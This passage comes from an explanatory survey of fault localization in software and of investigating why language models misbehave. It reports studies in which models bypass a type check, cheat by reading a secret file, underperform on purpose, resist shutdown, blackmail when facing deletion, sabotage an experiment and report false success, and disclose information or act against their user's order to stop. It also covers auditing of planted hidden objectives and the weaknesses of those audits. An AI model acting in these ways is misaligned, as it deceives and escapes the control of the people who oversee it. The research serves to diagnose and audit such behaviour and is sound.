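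Metallaxis had the best average score on planted faults and the second worst on real ones. MUSE did badly on both by this measure, but far worse on real faults. On average, a programmer using it would have to read about 21% of the program before reaching a real fault, compared with 8% for a planted one. MUSE does better on planted faults because a planted fault is often one small edit, which another small edit can undo. MUSE sometimes makes that exact repair by chance and gives the line the top score. Almost no real fault can be repaired with one small edit. Researchers who plant faults in language models run a similar risk of overrating their methods.

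Real fixes are also more spread out. Pearson and colleagues report that 76% of them involve several statements, so it isn't obvious how many of those statements a method must identify to have found the fault. One may be enough for an experienced developer, while an automatic repair program may need them all. The researchers scored the methods under both assumptions, and under one in between, and got much the same results.

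In 30% of cases the fix only adds code. In these faults of omission, every existing line is correct but something is missing, such as a check for an empty file, so engineers can only look for places where the missing code could go. In one of the real bugs, a function in a JavaScript compiler returned "true" for two kinds of expression and should also have done so for a third. The developer put the new check after the other two, but it would have worked just as well before or between them. Pearson and colleagues went through such faults by hand and counted any suitable place as a correct answer.

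### Patches that pass the tests

Parnin and Orso also found a possible benefit of the ranked list. The Tetris fault was in the settings for the square block, which specified the wrong number of orientations. Several students changed the rotation code to stop the block from rotating, which hid the symptom but left the settings wrong. All of these students had worked without the list, and nobody who used it proposed such a fix. This observation covers only one bug, and Parnin and Orso call it preliminary, but it suggests that knowing a fault's location can improve the repair even when it doesn't make it faster.

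Professionals also write patches that pass the test without correctly fixing the bug. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) had 12 experienced programmers diagnose and repair 27 real bugs in find and grep, two widely used search programs. Of their 290 patches, 97% passed the test that had revealed the bug, but only 63% passed the researchers' review. Of the 108 rejected patches, 60 broke something else and 22 fixed only part of the problem. Another 19 treated the symptom, for example by deleting a check so that it could no longer fail, and 7 changed something they shouldn't have, such as an outside library.

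One of the bugs shows how a partial fix can pass the original test. The command "find -mtime -2" should list files less than two days old, but it listed those exactly two days old. A function that read the minus sign also moved a pointer past it, so when the program called the function again, it read only the "2". A correct patch can give the function a copy of the pointer, or move the pointer back after the first call. One incorrect patch moved it back only if the sign was a minus. The original test passed, but "+2" still gave the wrong files. Someone could easily make this mistake if they knew which function was at fault but not that the moved pointer causes the failure for both signs.

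The programmers took 32 minutes on average to diagnose a bug and 16 to write the patch. About 85% gave essentially the same explanation of a typical bug, but they agreed less about how to fix it. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct patch used a different idea from the original developer's.

Automated repair has the same weakness, because the tests are usually its only measure of success. GenProg, an early system, generates variants of a program by copying, moving and deleting statements, and searches for one that passes all the tests. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined patches from GenProg and two similar systems. Most were wrong, and the great majority amounted to deleting functionality. If a feature crashes and no test checks that it works, removing it makes every test pass. The same year, Edward Smith and colleagues found that many automatic patches failed some of the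 tests that the repair systems hadn't used. Researchers say such patches overfit, meaning that they satisfy the available tests but not the program's purpose. Training a language model until it passes an evaluation can similarly produce a symptom patch.

### Do coding agents need to be told where the fault is?

Coding agents hardly need a localization tool on small programs. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 one-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles that were typically about a dozen lines long. Three agents picked out the faulty line in 98.2% to 99.9% of cases just by reading the code and a description of the puzzle. Rewriting the programs to look unfamiliar lowered the worst result only to 96.7%. But the programs were tiny, and each had a precise specification and exactly one wrong line.

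Larger projects take much more searching. Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOC*, found that agents spent 48% of their turns looking for the fault before writing their first patch. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, tested whether lists of likely fault locations from six recent localization methods helped three models fix real bugs in Python and Java projects. Compared with having no list, success rates fell in 17 of the 18 pairings of model and method, by up to 4.45 percentage points, and rose by 0.40 points in the other. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

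The lists added little because the agents found a relevant file on their own in at least 88.6% of cases, and usually far more. Bugs that are easy to locate also tend to be easy to fix. Without one method's list, GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 79.2% of the bugs that the method located on its first guess, compared with 63.0% of those it missed entirely. The lists helped agents reach the right file sooner, but making them often used more computation than they saved.

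Shi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Luna perfect information. Some runs had the function or class that the developer's patch changed, some had a short description of the cause, and some had both. The table gives the percentage of bugs repaired.

| Set of bugs | No hint | True location | Cause | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 Python bugs) | 73.4 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| The same bugs, with clues to the location removed from the report | 68.4 | 73.0 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
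| SWE-bench Multimodal (480 bugs reported with images) | 33.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 | 42.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro (221 larger bugs) | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.9 |

Even the true location added only 1.9 to 4.6 points. In the first three rows, the cause alone helped more than the location alone, and the two together helped most. This is some of the most direct evidence that explaining a fault helps repair in a way that locating it doesn't. The advantage may be overstated, because a model wrote the descriptions after seeing the correct patch. Its instructions ruled out locations and fixes, but the descriptions may still contain some hints. In the last row, adding the cause to the location brought no further improvement. Shi and colleagues ran each task only once, and the gap of 0.9 points in that row represents only two bugs.

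Weaker agents seem to gain more from being told where the faulty code is. *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) tested three models on the same 500 Python bugs, and they repaired 44.7% on average. Naming the files to change raised this to 52.4%, a gain of 7.7 points, whereas the same kind of hint gave GPT-5.6 Luna only 0.8 points. Some of the gain may come from speed, because the hints shortened the runs and any run over 30 minutes counted as a failure. Even with the right files, each model left between 196 and 267 bugs unrepaired. Location also matters more when the repair system can't search for itself. *IssueExec* (2026) reports that improving the locating stage in a fixed sequence of steps raised the share of bugs repaired from 32.00% to 37.67%.

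Giving a repair agent a wrong explanation of a fault can be worse than giving it none. Tamoyan and colleagues built a system that passes the agent the suspected location, the root cause and an idea for the solution. Across ten combinations of model and agent software, the system raised the repair rate by 4.39 percentage points on average, but it lowered the rate by 4 to 5 points for one of the five models. For one combination, another model graded each explanation against the correct patch. The repair rate rose from 74.8% to 80.4% where the explanation was good and fell from 38.5% to 31.3% where it was poor. In a separate experiment, removing the idea for the solution did more harm than removing any other part, so the gains don't come from location and explanation alone.

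All of these repair studies count a bug as fixed when the patch passes the benchmark's tests, so they may miss the kinds of mistake that Böhme and colleagues caught by review. They also treat the location of the developer's patch as the correct one, although a repair would often work elsewhere too. Shi and colleagues compared successful patches for the same bug and found that they changed different lines in 39% of the Python cases and 45% of the Java ones. They also read 40 runs in which none of the suggested locations matched the developer's patch. In 23 of them, the agent still made its main edit in the suggested code, and nine of those patches passed the tests.

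## What does a failed evaluation reveal about why a model misbehaved?

When a language model fails an evaluation, the record of what it did usually fits several explanations, and its developers have no faulty line of code to read. Singh and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, ten easy arithmetic questions and a documentation file saying that any model that scored above 50% would lose its knowledge of arithmetic and would not be deployed. R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. It may have been trying to avoid those consequences, or it may have taken the file as a request for a low score, and the wrong answers look the same in both cases.

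Model forensics is the attempt to tell such explanations apart after someone catches a model doing something suspicious. The central question is whether the action was misalignment or a mistake, which depends on whether the model knew it was violating the user's intent. R1 was misaligned in this sense if it knew the user wanted correct answers.

### How an investigation proceeds

Investigators usually start by reading the chain of thought. R1's chain of thought often showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to do well or badly. But a model's written reasoning can omit or misstate what drives its output, so *Model Incrimination* uses it to generate hypotheses and then tests them by experiment. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) advises researchers to write down two to five other explanations, such as role-play, confusion or a loss of capability,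 so that they don't settle on the first plausible one. It also recommends adding a harmless change as a control, to check that the effect is specific to the suspected cause.

The next step is to find an edit to the prompt or environment for which the hypotheses predict different results. If R1 wanted to avoid the consequences, making it clearer that the file was not an instruction should have had little effect. If R1 had misunderstood the file, that change should have stopped the low scores. Singh and colleagues tried two edits. One removed a sentence about deciding whether to deploy the model, marked the passage on consequences as a note for developers, and made the documentation longer. The other moved the passage to a list of past changes, which indicated that the policy still applied but that the model was not meant to see it. Neither edit told R1 to do its best, yet deliberate underperformance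 fell to 4.2%, so most of R1's problem came from how the test presented its rules.

Investigators can rarely check their conclusions about a model's motives against a known answer, so *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments. These experiments need different weaknesses. If investigators ask a model three times why it did something, all three answers could be wrong for the same reason. Collecting better evidence takes time, since a single comparison can require hundreds of runs when the effect is small.

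### A whistleblower with several reasons

In one of their more complicated cases, Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a model from China's Moonshot AI, to improve a company's email seeking investment. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client was a government security agency in Myanmar, which used the product to track ethnic minorities. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. The researchers then changed the files and instructions to see which details mattered.

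| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |
| Ethical content removed, with the client tracking vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention that the agent works largely unsupervised | 51% |
| Legal review states that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Legal review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Country changed from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
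| Several of these factors and others removed together | about 3% |

Ethical concern had the largest effect of any single factor, but more than half of the warnings still occurred without it. A developer who addressed only that cause would therefore prevent only some of the unauthorised disclosures.

Changing the company's country at first lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%, which was not statistically significant. The change still made little difference after the researchers removed several stronger factors (18% against 13%). One remaining sentence said that the company's investor materials described the client vaguely, which gave Kimi a separate reason to object. Once the researchers removed that sentence too, moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tested each factor only once, in the original setting, would have ruled out the country.

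How often Kimi disclosed the surveillance also depended on who would receive the email. It did so in 88% of emails to the board and 65% of those to new investors, but in only 29% of emails to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If Kimi had disclosed the surveillance simply to expose abuses, it should have told the reporter and the regulator more often. Singh and colleagues conclude that Kimi was partly protecting people who were about to make a financial decision without the full facts.

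Kimi's own explanations gave a different impression of what mattered most. When the researchers required a written justification for each edit to the email, Kimi cited protecting investors and complying with the law in nearly every one, and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content reduced the warnings far more than removing the legal or financial concerns did. Kimi's answers agreed better with the experiments when it had to rank five motives, and it most often put human rights first. But the researchers had drawn up those five after their earlier analysis, so the ranking shows that Kimi can pick out the strongest factor from a good list. The justifications might have misled an investigator who didn't already have such a list.

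### Laziness without a cover-up

One study in *Model Incrimination* tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. The task was to add an automatic type check to a software library and then save one small file. The check prevented anyone from saving a change while the library contained type errors, and it already contained many, so the file was blocked. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks about how much work the fixes would take.

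If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have cheated less when there was less to do. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have advised the same for someone else's project, but it never did. These results are fairly good evidence of laziness, in the limited sense of a tendency to choose the easier course.

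It is unclear whether Kimi knew the user would object, because its reasoning sometimes presented the workaround as better than what the user had asked for. To look for signs that it did know, the researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. The narrow option would have hidden the workaround, but Kimi did not choose it more often after cheating than after doing the job properly, so they found no evidence of a cover-up. This is only weak evidence that Kimi didn't know the user would object, since it may have recognised the test, failed to see that the narrow option would help, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

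Even this incomplete diagnosis narrows the choice of fixes. Clearer instructions would probably do little if Kimi had already identified the errors as needing correction. Its developer might instead change what training rewards, while a company using the model could block any attempt to bypass the check.

### Three alarming behaviours with other explanations

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve simple problems on a machine that was about to shut down. Some disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, which looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it saw as its main goal. Gemini stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority,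 and the same clarification worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

Palisade's own results cast doubt on this account's implication that a sentence in the prompt is enough to repair the fault. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes tests of increasingly forceful instructions, the last of which put shutdown above every other instruction. Clearer wording reduced the resistance but often did not end it in OpenAI's models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later paper covering 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer would normally put such a rule.

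Readers of the Google DeepMind study also disputed the word "ambiguity". In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter suggested that the model had a general motive to stay on, because doing so helps with many goals, but that this motive was too weak to override an explicit order. A reply distinguished this from a narrower motive to resist shutdown only because it would interrupt the current task. A clear prompt can stop the resistance in either case, but the two motives would call for different repairs, because a model with the general one might also resist between tasks or when the prompt lacks an explicit order.

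In the second case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of test runs where it faced deletion. The prompt had told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning had a negligible effect on whether the models blackmailed anyone. An operator can easily leave such an instruction out of a prompt, but the remaining 18% still has to be fixed in the model itself. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on these tests.

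In the third case, Anthropic planted fake defamatory material about itself in Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, and the model responded by fabricating search results. The company's system card (a report published with a model) traces this to training against prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in material a model reads. Claude had learned to ignore such material and took the defamatory results for an attack, though its response looked like dishonesty on Anthropic's behalf. More general honesty training might not address this cause. A more direct fix would be to train the model to tell users when it is ignoring a suspicious page, while keeping its resistance to real attacks.

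These cases don't show that alarming behaviour is usually innocent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a much broader test, described in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, with 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. The researchers randomly varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and counted how often the models broke rules or acted against people's intentions. Six of the features were strategic, meaning they would matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. These included human monitoring, threats to the model's continued operation, and a conflict between the model's goals and those of the people in charge. The other six included the date and explicit instructions not to misbehave.

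Strategic features accounted for roughly half of the changes in behaviour, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. A goal conflict, for example, made misbehaviour about 1.5 times as common. AISI takes these results as evidence that some of the earlier incidents partly reflected genuine misalignment. But the even split depends on which 12 features the researchers chose, and they don't know why a goal conflict has this effect. It might give the model a motive or simply draw its attention to the opportunity.

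### What did the edit change?

An edit that looks like a direct test of a hypothesis can fail to test it. Singh and colleagues first tried to clear up R1's confusion by adding a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 often acknowledged the sentence but then gave more weight to the documentation. An investigator who looked only at the scores might have concluded that R1 understood the request and was defying it.

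Other edits change more than the factor being tested. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. It could also find out which file contained the number, and it cheated by reading that file in 76.8% of runs. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell to 56.5%. But the new wording also led Kimi to think more often of hacking puzzles, where the goal is to find a hidden trick. That probably encouraged cheating, so the effect of the serious framing may have been larger than the drop.

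A successful edit can also lend support to the wrong explanation. The edits that worked on R1 also eliminated deliberate underperformance in OpenAI's o3, which had started at 31.6%. Singh and colleagues are less confident about this case because they couldn't read o3's full chain of thought. Earlier evidence also suggests that confusion isn't the whole explanation. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues varied both the prompt and the consequences of a high score. They found that o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not under control consequences. It sometimes underperformed in this way even when the prompt didn't mention deployment.

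The two groups used different documentation, so both could be right about their own test. But an investigator who tries enough edits could probably find one that stops almost any misbehaviour, and then describe whatever it removed as the source of confusion. Investigators can reduce this risk by clarifying the same point with several different edits and checking the model's reasoning after each one. They can also develop the edits on one model and then apply them unchanged to another, as Singh and colleagues did with o3.

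### Tests that models recognise

Most of these experiments are set in invented companies, and a model that realises this may behave differently than it would in real use. Kroiz and Singh, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, warn that such settings can be contrived in many ways. In fewer than 10% of runs in the funding-email study, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test, and it issued warnings about as often in those runs as in the rest. These results are reassuring only if Kimi usually mentions its suspicions when it has them.

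Lynch and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a more serious behaviour. They placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional research project at Google DeepMind, where it had objected to an experiment on a model's ability to report on itself. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced the data for the planned intervention with zeros and then reported success. The sabotage occurred in 7 of the 12 runs in which the model said it suspected a test, and in 4 of the other 8. These rates are too similar, and the numbers too small, to show that the suspicion caused the sabotage. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also voiced such suspicions more often than any other model, and Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that both the sabotage and the voiced suspicions came from recognising the scenario as a test.

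More realistic simulations solve part of the problem. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* tested three Claude models in a simulated coding environment. The models couldn't reliably tell records of everyday tasks run there from records of real use, but they could still pick out the alignment tests if asked. None of the three sabotaged research in these tests, although two often refused to help with certain safety tasks. AISI cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success.

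### Incidents nobody can replay

Investigators can avoid invented settings by studying a real incident, but only if they can recreate its conditions. They need the complete transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. These may not be enough, because the agent may have used a live website or service that has since changed. Investigators can ask a language model to imitate the original, but the imitation may leave out the detail that triggered the behaviour.

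Randomness in models' decisions also makes failures harder to explain. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that identified this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. In the secret-number test, Kimi K2.5 cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. Singh and colleagues then took the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six and had the model continue from there. It cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. A company that reran the whole task a few times might never see the cheating again, but one that had saved the reasoning could restart from different points to find where cheating became likely. This would locate the paragraph that matters, but wouldn't explain why the model wrote it.

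### Is there a motive to find?

Asking why a model acted assumes that it had a reasonably stable reason. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers about the secret number cast some doubt on that assumption. When researchers asked it right after it had cheated, it called its solution legitimate in 16 of 20 cases, but it never did so when it judged the same kind of run as an outside observer. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model had rationalised its behaviour. The two situations may instead have triggered different processes, neither of which represents what the model "really" believes. The discrepancy slightly weakens the type-checker study, because Kimi's advice about someone else's project may not reveal how it understood its own.

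Small details can also create or remove an apparent motive. In another test, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had secretly made an evaluation easier in order to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a human whistleblower. In its reasoning, R1 often cited consistency with its former self. But it hid the tampering much less often when the researchers removed a single line in which the earlier copy said it hoped R1 would understand, so this preference for consistency is hardly a fixed trait.

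Investigators can avoid some of these problems by treating a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, without assuming that it resembles a human desire. They can then test a proposed motive by using it to predict what the model will do in situations they haven't tried. Singh and colleagues suggest this as a measure of understanding, though they admit they would have little confidence in such predictions for at least one model, DeepSeek V3.2. If a proposed motive doesn't help predict behaviour outside the original test, a developer can't use it to tell where else a repair has to work.

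### Why not respond to the behaviour alone?

A company that deploys a model might reasonably object that sabotage does the same damage whatever its motive. The company should revoke the model's permissions, restore the damaged files and warn anyone affected before it starts a long investigation. If a simple precaution works equally well against confusion and defiance, the company may never need to know which one caused the damage.

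The motive matters more when choosing a response. Lynch and colleagues argue that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that sees it and carries on. One of their cases shows how responding only to the behaviour could backfire. The founder of a fictional start-up was closing it down and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 had read the evidence but still sent investors a notice with his misleading figures and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In a second, it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence and passed information to the company's lawyer. It then warned the investors, even though the founder had told it to stop acting.

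A developer who saw only the first run might train GPT-5.5 to act more readily on signs of fraud. That could help if the model had overlooked the evidence, but it might also produce more cases like the third run, in which the model acted without its user's knowledge. If the model had recognised the fraud and helped anyway, better fraud detection would help little. The developer would need to train it to refuse openly and leave any further action to people.

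### A diagnosis that didn't carry over

In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents on simulated security tasks. One task required an agent to find a generated value on a network, complete other actions, and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 5 of 15 runs, which looked like poor memory. But it found the value in only six runs, and succeeded in five of those, so nine of the ten failures occurred before it had a value to remember. Even a carefully tested diagnosis like this may apply to only one version of a model.

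The transcripts suggested a cause. The agent kept trying to log in to one service instead of exploring the web services, where the information was. To test this, Shao and colleagues sent it a short message that explained which services were which, without revealing the value or where to find it. In comparison runs, they sent a message of the same length with no useful information. Across 87 matched pairs of runs, the agent found the value 95.4% of the time with the explanation and 65.5% without it. The share of completed tasks rose from 64.4% to 94.3%. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, since the two messages differed only in content and the researchers had fixed the design in advance.

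They then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same tasks and messages, and this time the explanation made the agent less likely to find the value. Finding the value also no longer reliably led to success, because many of the newer model's failures came later in the task. A company that had permanently added the explanation to its prompt would have fixed the old model's problem but made the new model worse at this task. It would have needed to repeat the comparison when it upgraded, even if the overall success rate had hardly changed.

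## How often do investigators find the right cause when the answer is known?

Singh and colleagues concluded that DeepSeek R1 had misread its documentation, but they had no known cause to check this against. To measure how often such conclusions are right, researchers need cases where the cause is known. Some plant a fault in a model or a run and test whether an investigator can find it. Others collect real failures and have experts agree on the cause. The investigator usually already knows that something is wrong, so only some of these experiments also measure detection.

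### Auditing games

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective. They taught it about the errors that reward models make, which are the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model came to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, including things that the training had never rewarded. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing the objective or the training method.

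Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. A fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. This is consistent with the idea that access matters, but one team's failure could also be due to skill or luck.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it. An agent with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its activations found the objective in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. The researchers told a second agent which behaviour to test for, and the test it wrote distinguished a model with that behaviour from an ordinary one in 88% of cases. A third agent held varied conversations in search of anything odd and found 7 of 10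 planted quirks. The gap between 88% and 13% suggests that testing for a known behaviour is much easier than discovering an unknown objective, but it isn't a precise measure of how much easier, because the tasks differed in several ways.

### Hidden behaviours in 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of targets from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two learned from example conversations that displayed the behaviour, and two from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess by rewarding evasive answers, and for one model in each pair they also penalised confessions.

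The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent was told that each target had a planted behaviour and could make up to ten guesses at the end of a run. The run counted as a success if another model judged any of them to be right. Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. On tests the researchers had written for each behaviour, all 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, so someone who knew what to look for could have detected it in every case.

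Correctly guessing what the model does doesn't fully locate the fault, because investigators still have to find the training examples responsible. But they would struggle to search the training data for the source if they couldn't identify the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried 12 extra tools, including three ways of getting a model to reveal more than it would in a normal chat. Prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer for it. User sampling has the model write the user's next message. Text completion has it continue a passage outside the chat format. The agent could apply these techniques itself, or a second model could generate many varied prompts for it.

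| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering means adding or removing a direction in a model's activations while it runs, here one associated with honest answers.

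The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and not penalised for confessing, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. On these harder targets, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of target better resembles a model that became misaligned by accident, so we can't use either figure to predict how an audit of a released model would go.

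### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

Several tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them in isolation, but gave the agent little or no help. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and propose three reasons for it.

One problem is that agents neglect their tools or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use text completion by hand, it never tried. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have said anyway. Automating the techniques solved much of this problem, which helps explain the top three rows of the table.

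Tools can also distract the agents that use them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read its summaries sent the target only about a third as many test messages as agents with plain chat. In half of the runs with summaries, agents used their messages to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents with plain chat almost never raised. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

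Finally, an agent may have the right evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The researchers examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into directions, called latents, that often match recognisable concepts. They found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the cheating. Petri's summaries of another model plainly described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery. Parnin and Orso's students made a similar mistake when they clicked on the faulty line and kept searching.

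The same tool can work well on another target. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat. Latents about AI governance led it to ask about policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of automated prefilling and text completion, without access to the model's activations.

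These planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. But few developers would deliberately train a model not to confess. The best current models are also well ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 and would probably make better use of the tools.

### Which step ruined the run?

An investigator working from an agent's log has to name a particular place in it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. The target is the decisive error step, which is the earliest step whose correction, with the later steps adjusted to match, would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* later adopted this definition.

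Three experts identified this step by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion. The answer key therefore consists of careful human judgements, some of which may be wrong.

The best method for identifying the responsible agent was to have GPT-4o read the whole log at once, which gave the right answer in 53.5% of cases. The best method for identifying the decisive step was to have it go through the log one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, which gave the right answer in 14.2%. Random guessing would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the step result was barely better than chance. There is no matching detection rate because every log in the set is a known failure.

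Accuracy was lower on longer logs, and every method scored close to zero on those of 93 to 130 steps. Near misses were fairly common. In logs from the set's one hand-crafted system, the whole-log method came within five steps of the right answer 43% of the time. All the methods correctly identified which of that system's agents caused the most failures, which may be precise enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first.

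Models have improved greatly since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* tested newer models on part of Who&When, and the table compares them with GPT-4o reading step by step. Each cell shows percentage accuracy, first for the agent and then for the step.

| | Short logs from automatically built systems | Longer logs from the hand-crafted system |
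|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29 / 19 | 12 / 4 |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 31 / 20 | 34 / 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 65 / 52 | 68 / 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 67 / 51 | 82 / 36 |

The 2026 percentages in the last column are consistent with a sample of only 28 logs, in which case a single log would shift them by nearly four points. *DeFA* first mapped which steps used the results of which others, and by doing so identified the right agent in 72.3% of all 184 logs and the right step in only 52.7%.

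### Errors planted in agent logs

When researchers plant an error in a run, they know what caused the failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a later collection of 12,326 failed runs. Researchers built it by introducing one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. On a sample of these runs, DeFA's best scores were 85.4% for identifying the agent at fault and 80.3% for identifying the step. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because scores on them are "nearly saturated".

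Planted errors may be easier to find because planting leaves clues. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier to pick out the faulty step using only the words in each step, not the task or the rest of the run. It was right in all 311 runs by an agent that plays text games and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another system. In one game, the agent says a book is ready to put away before finding it. A person would need to check an earlier step to notice the error, but the classifier picked the step without doing so.

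The game runs contain an even simpler clue. The faulty step is the last one with any recorded reasoning in 99.7% of runs, because the software stopped recording the agent's reasoning after planting the error. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the answers found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which had no training on these logs, found it in only 58.8% of runs. When the researchers added relevant reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, whereas the untrained models they tested lost at most 9. A company that used one of the trained models on its own failures would probably get confident answers that often named the wrong step.

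Another collection, AFTraj, contains both planted errors and failures that arose naturally. The table shows how often four methods identified the first faulty turn.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn's words | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, ranks first on planted errors but well behind the two untrained models on natural failures. The type of task may explain part of the difference, because all the coding failures in this set were planted and most of the failures in tool tasks were natural. On tool tasks alone, the gap between planted and natural failures shrinks to about 10 points for both trained methods, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 68. For GPT-4.1, natural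 failures were no harder than planted ones. The clues seem mainly to inflate the scores of methods trained on them.

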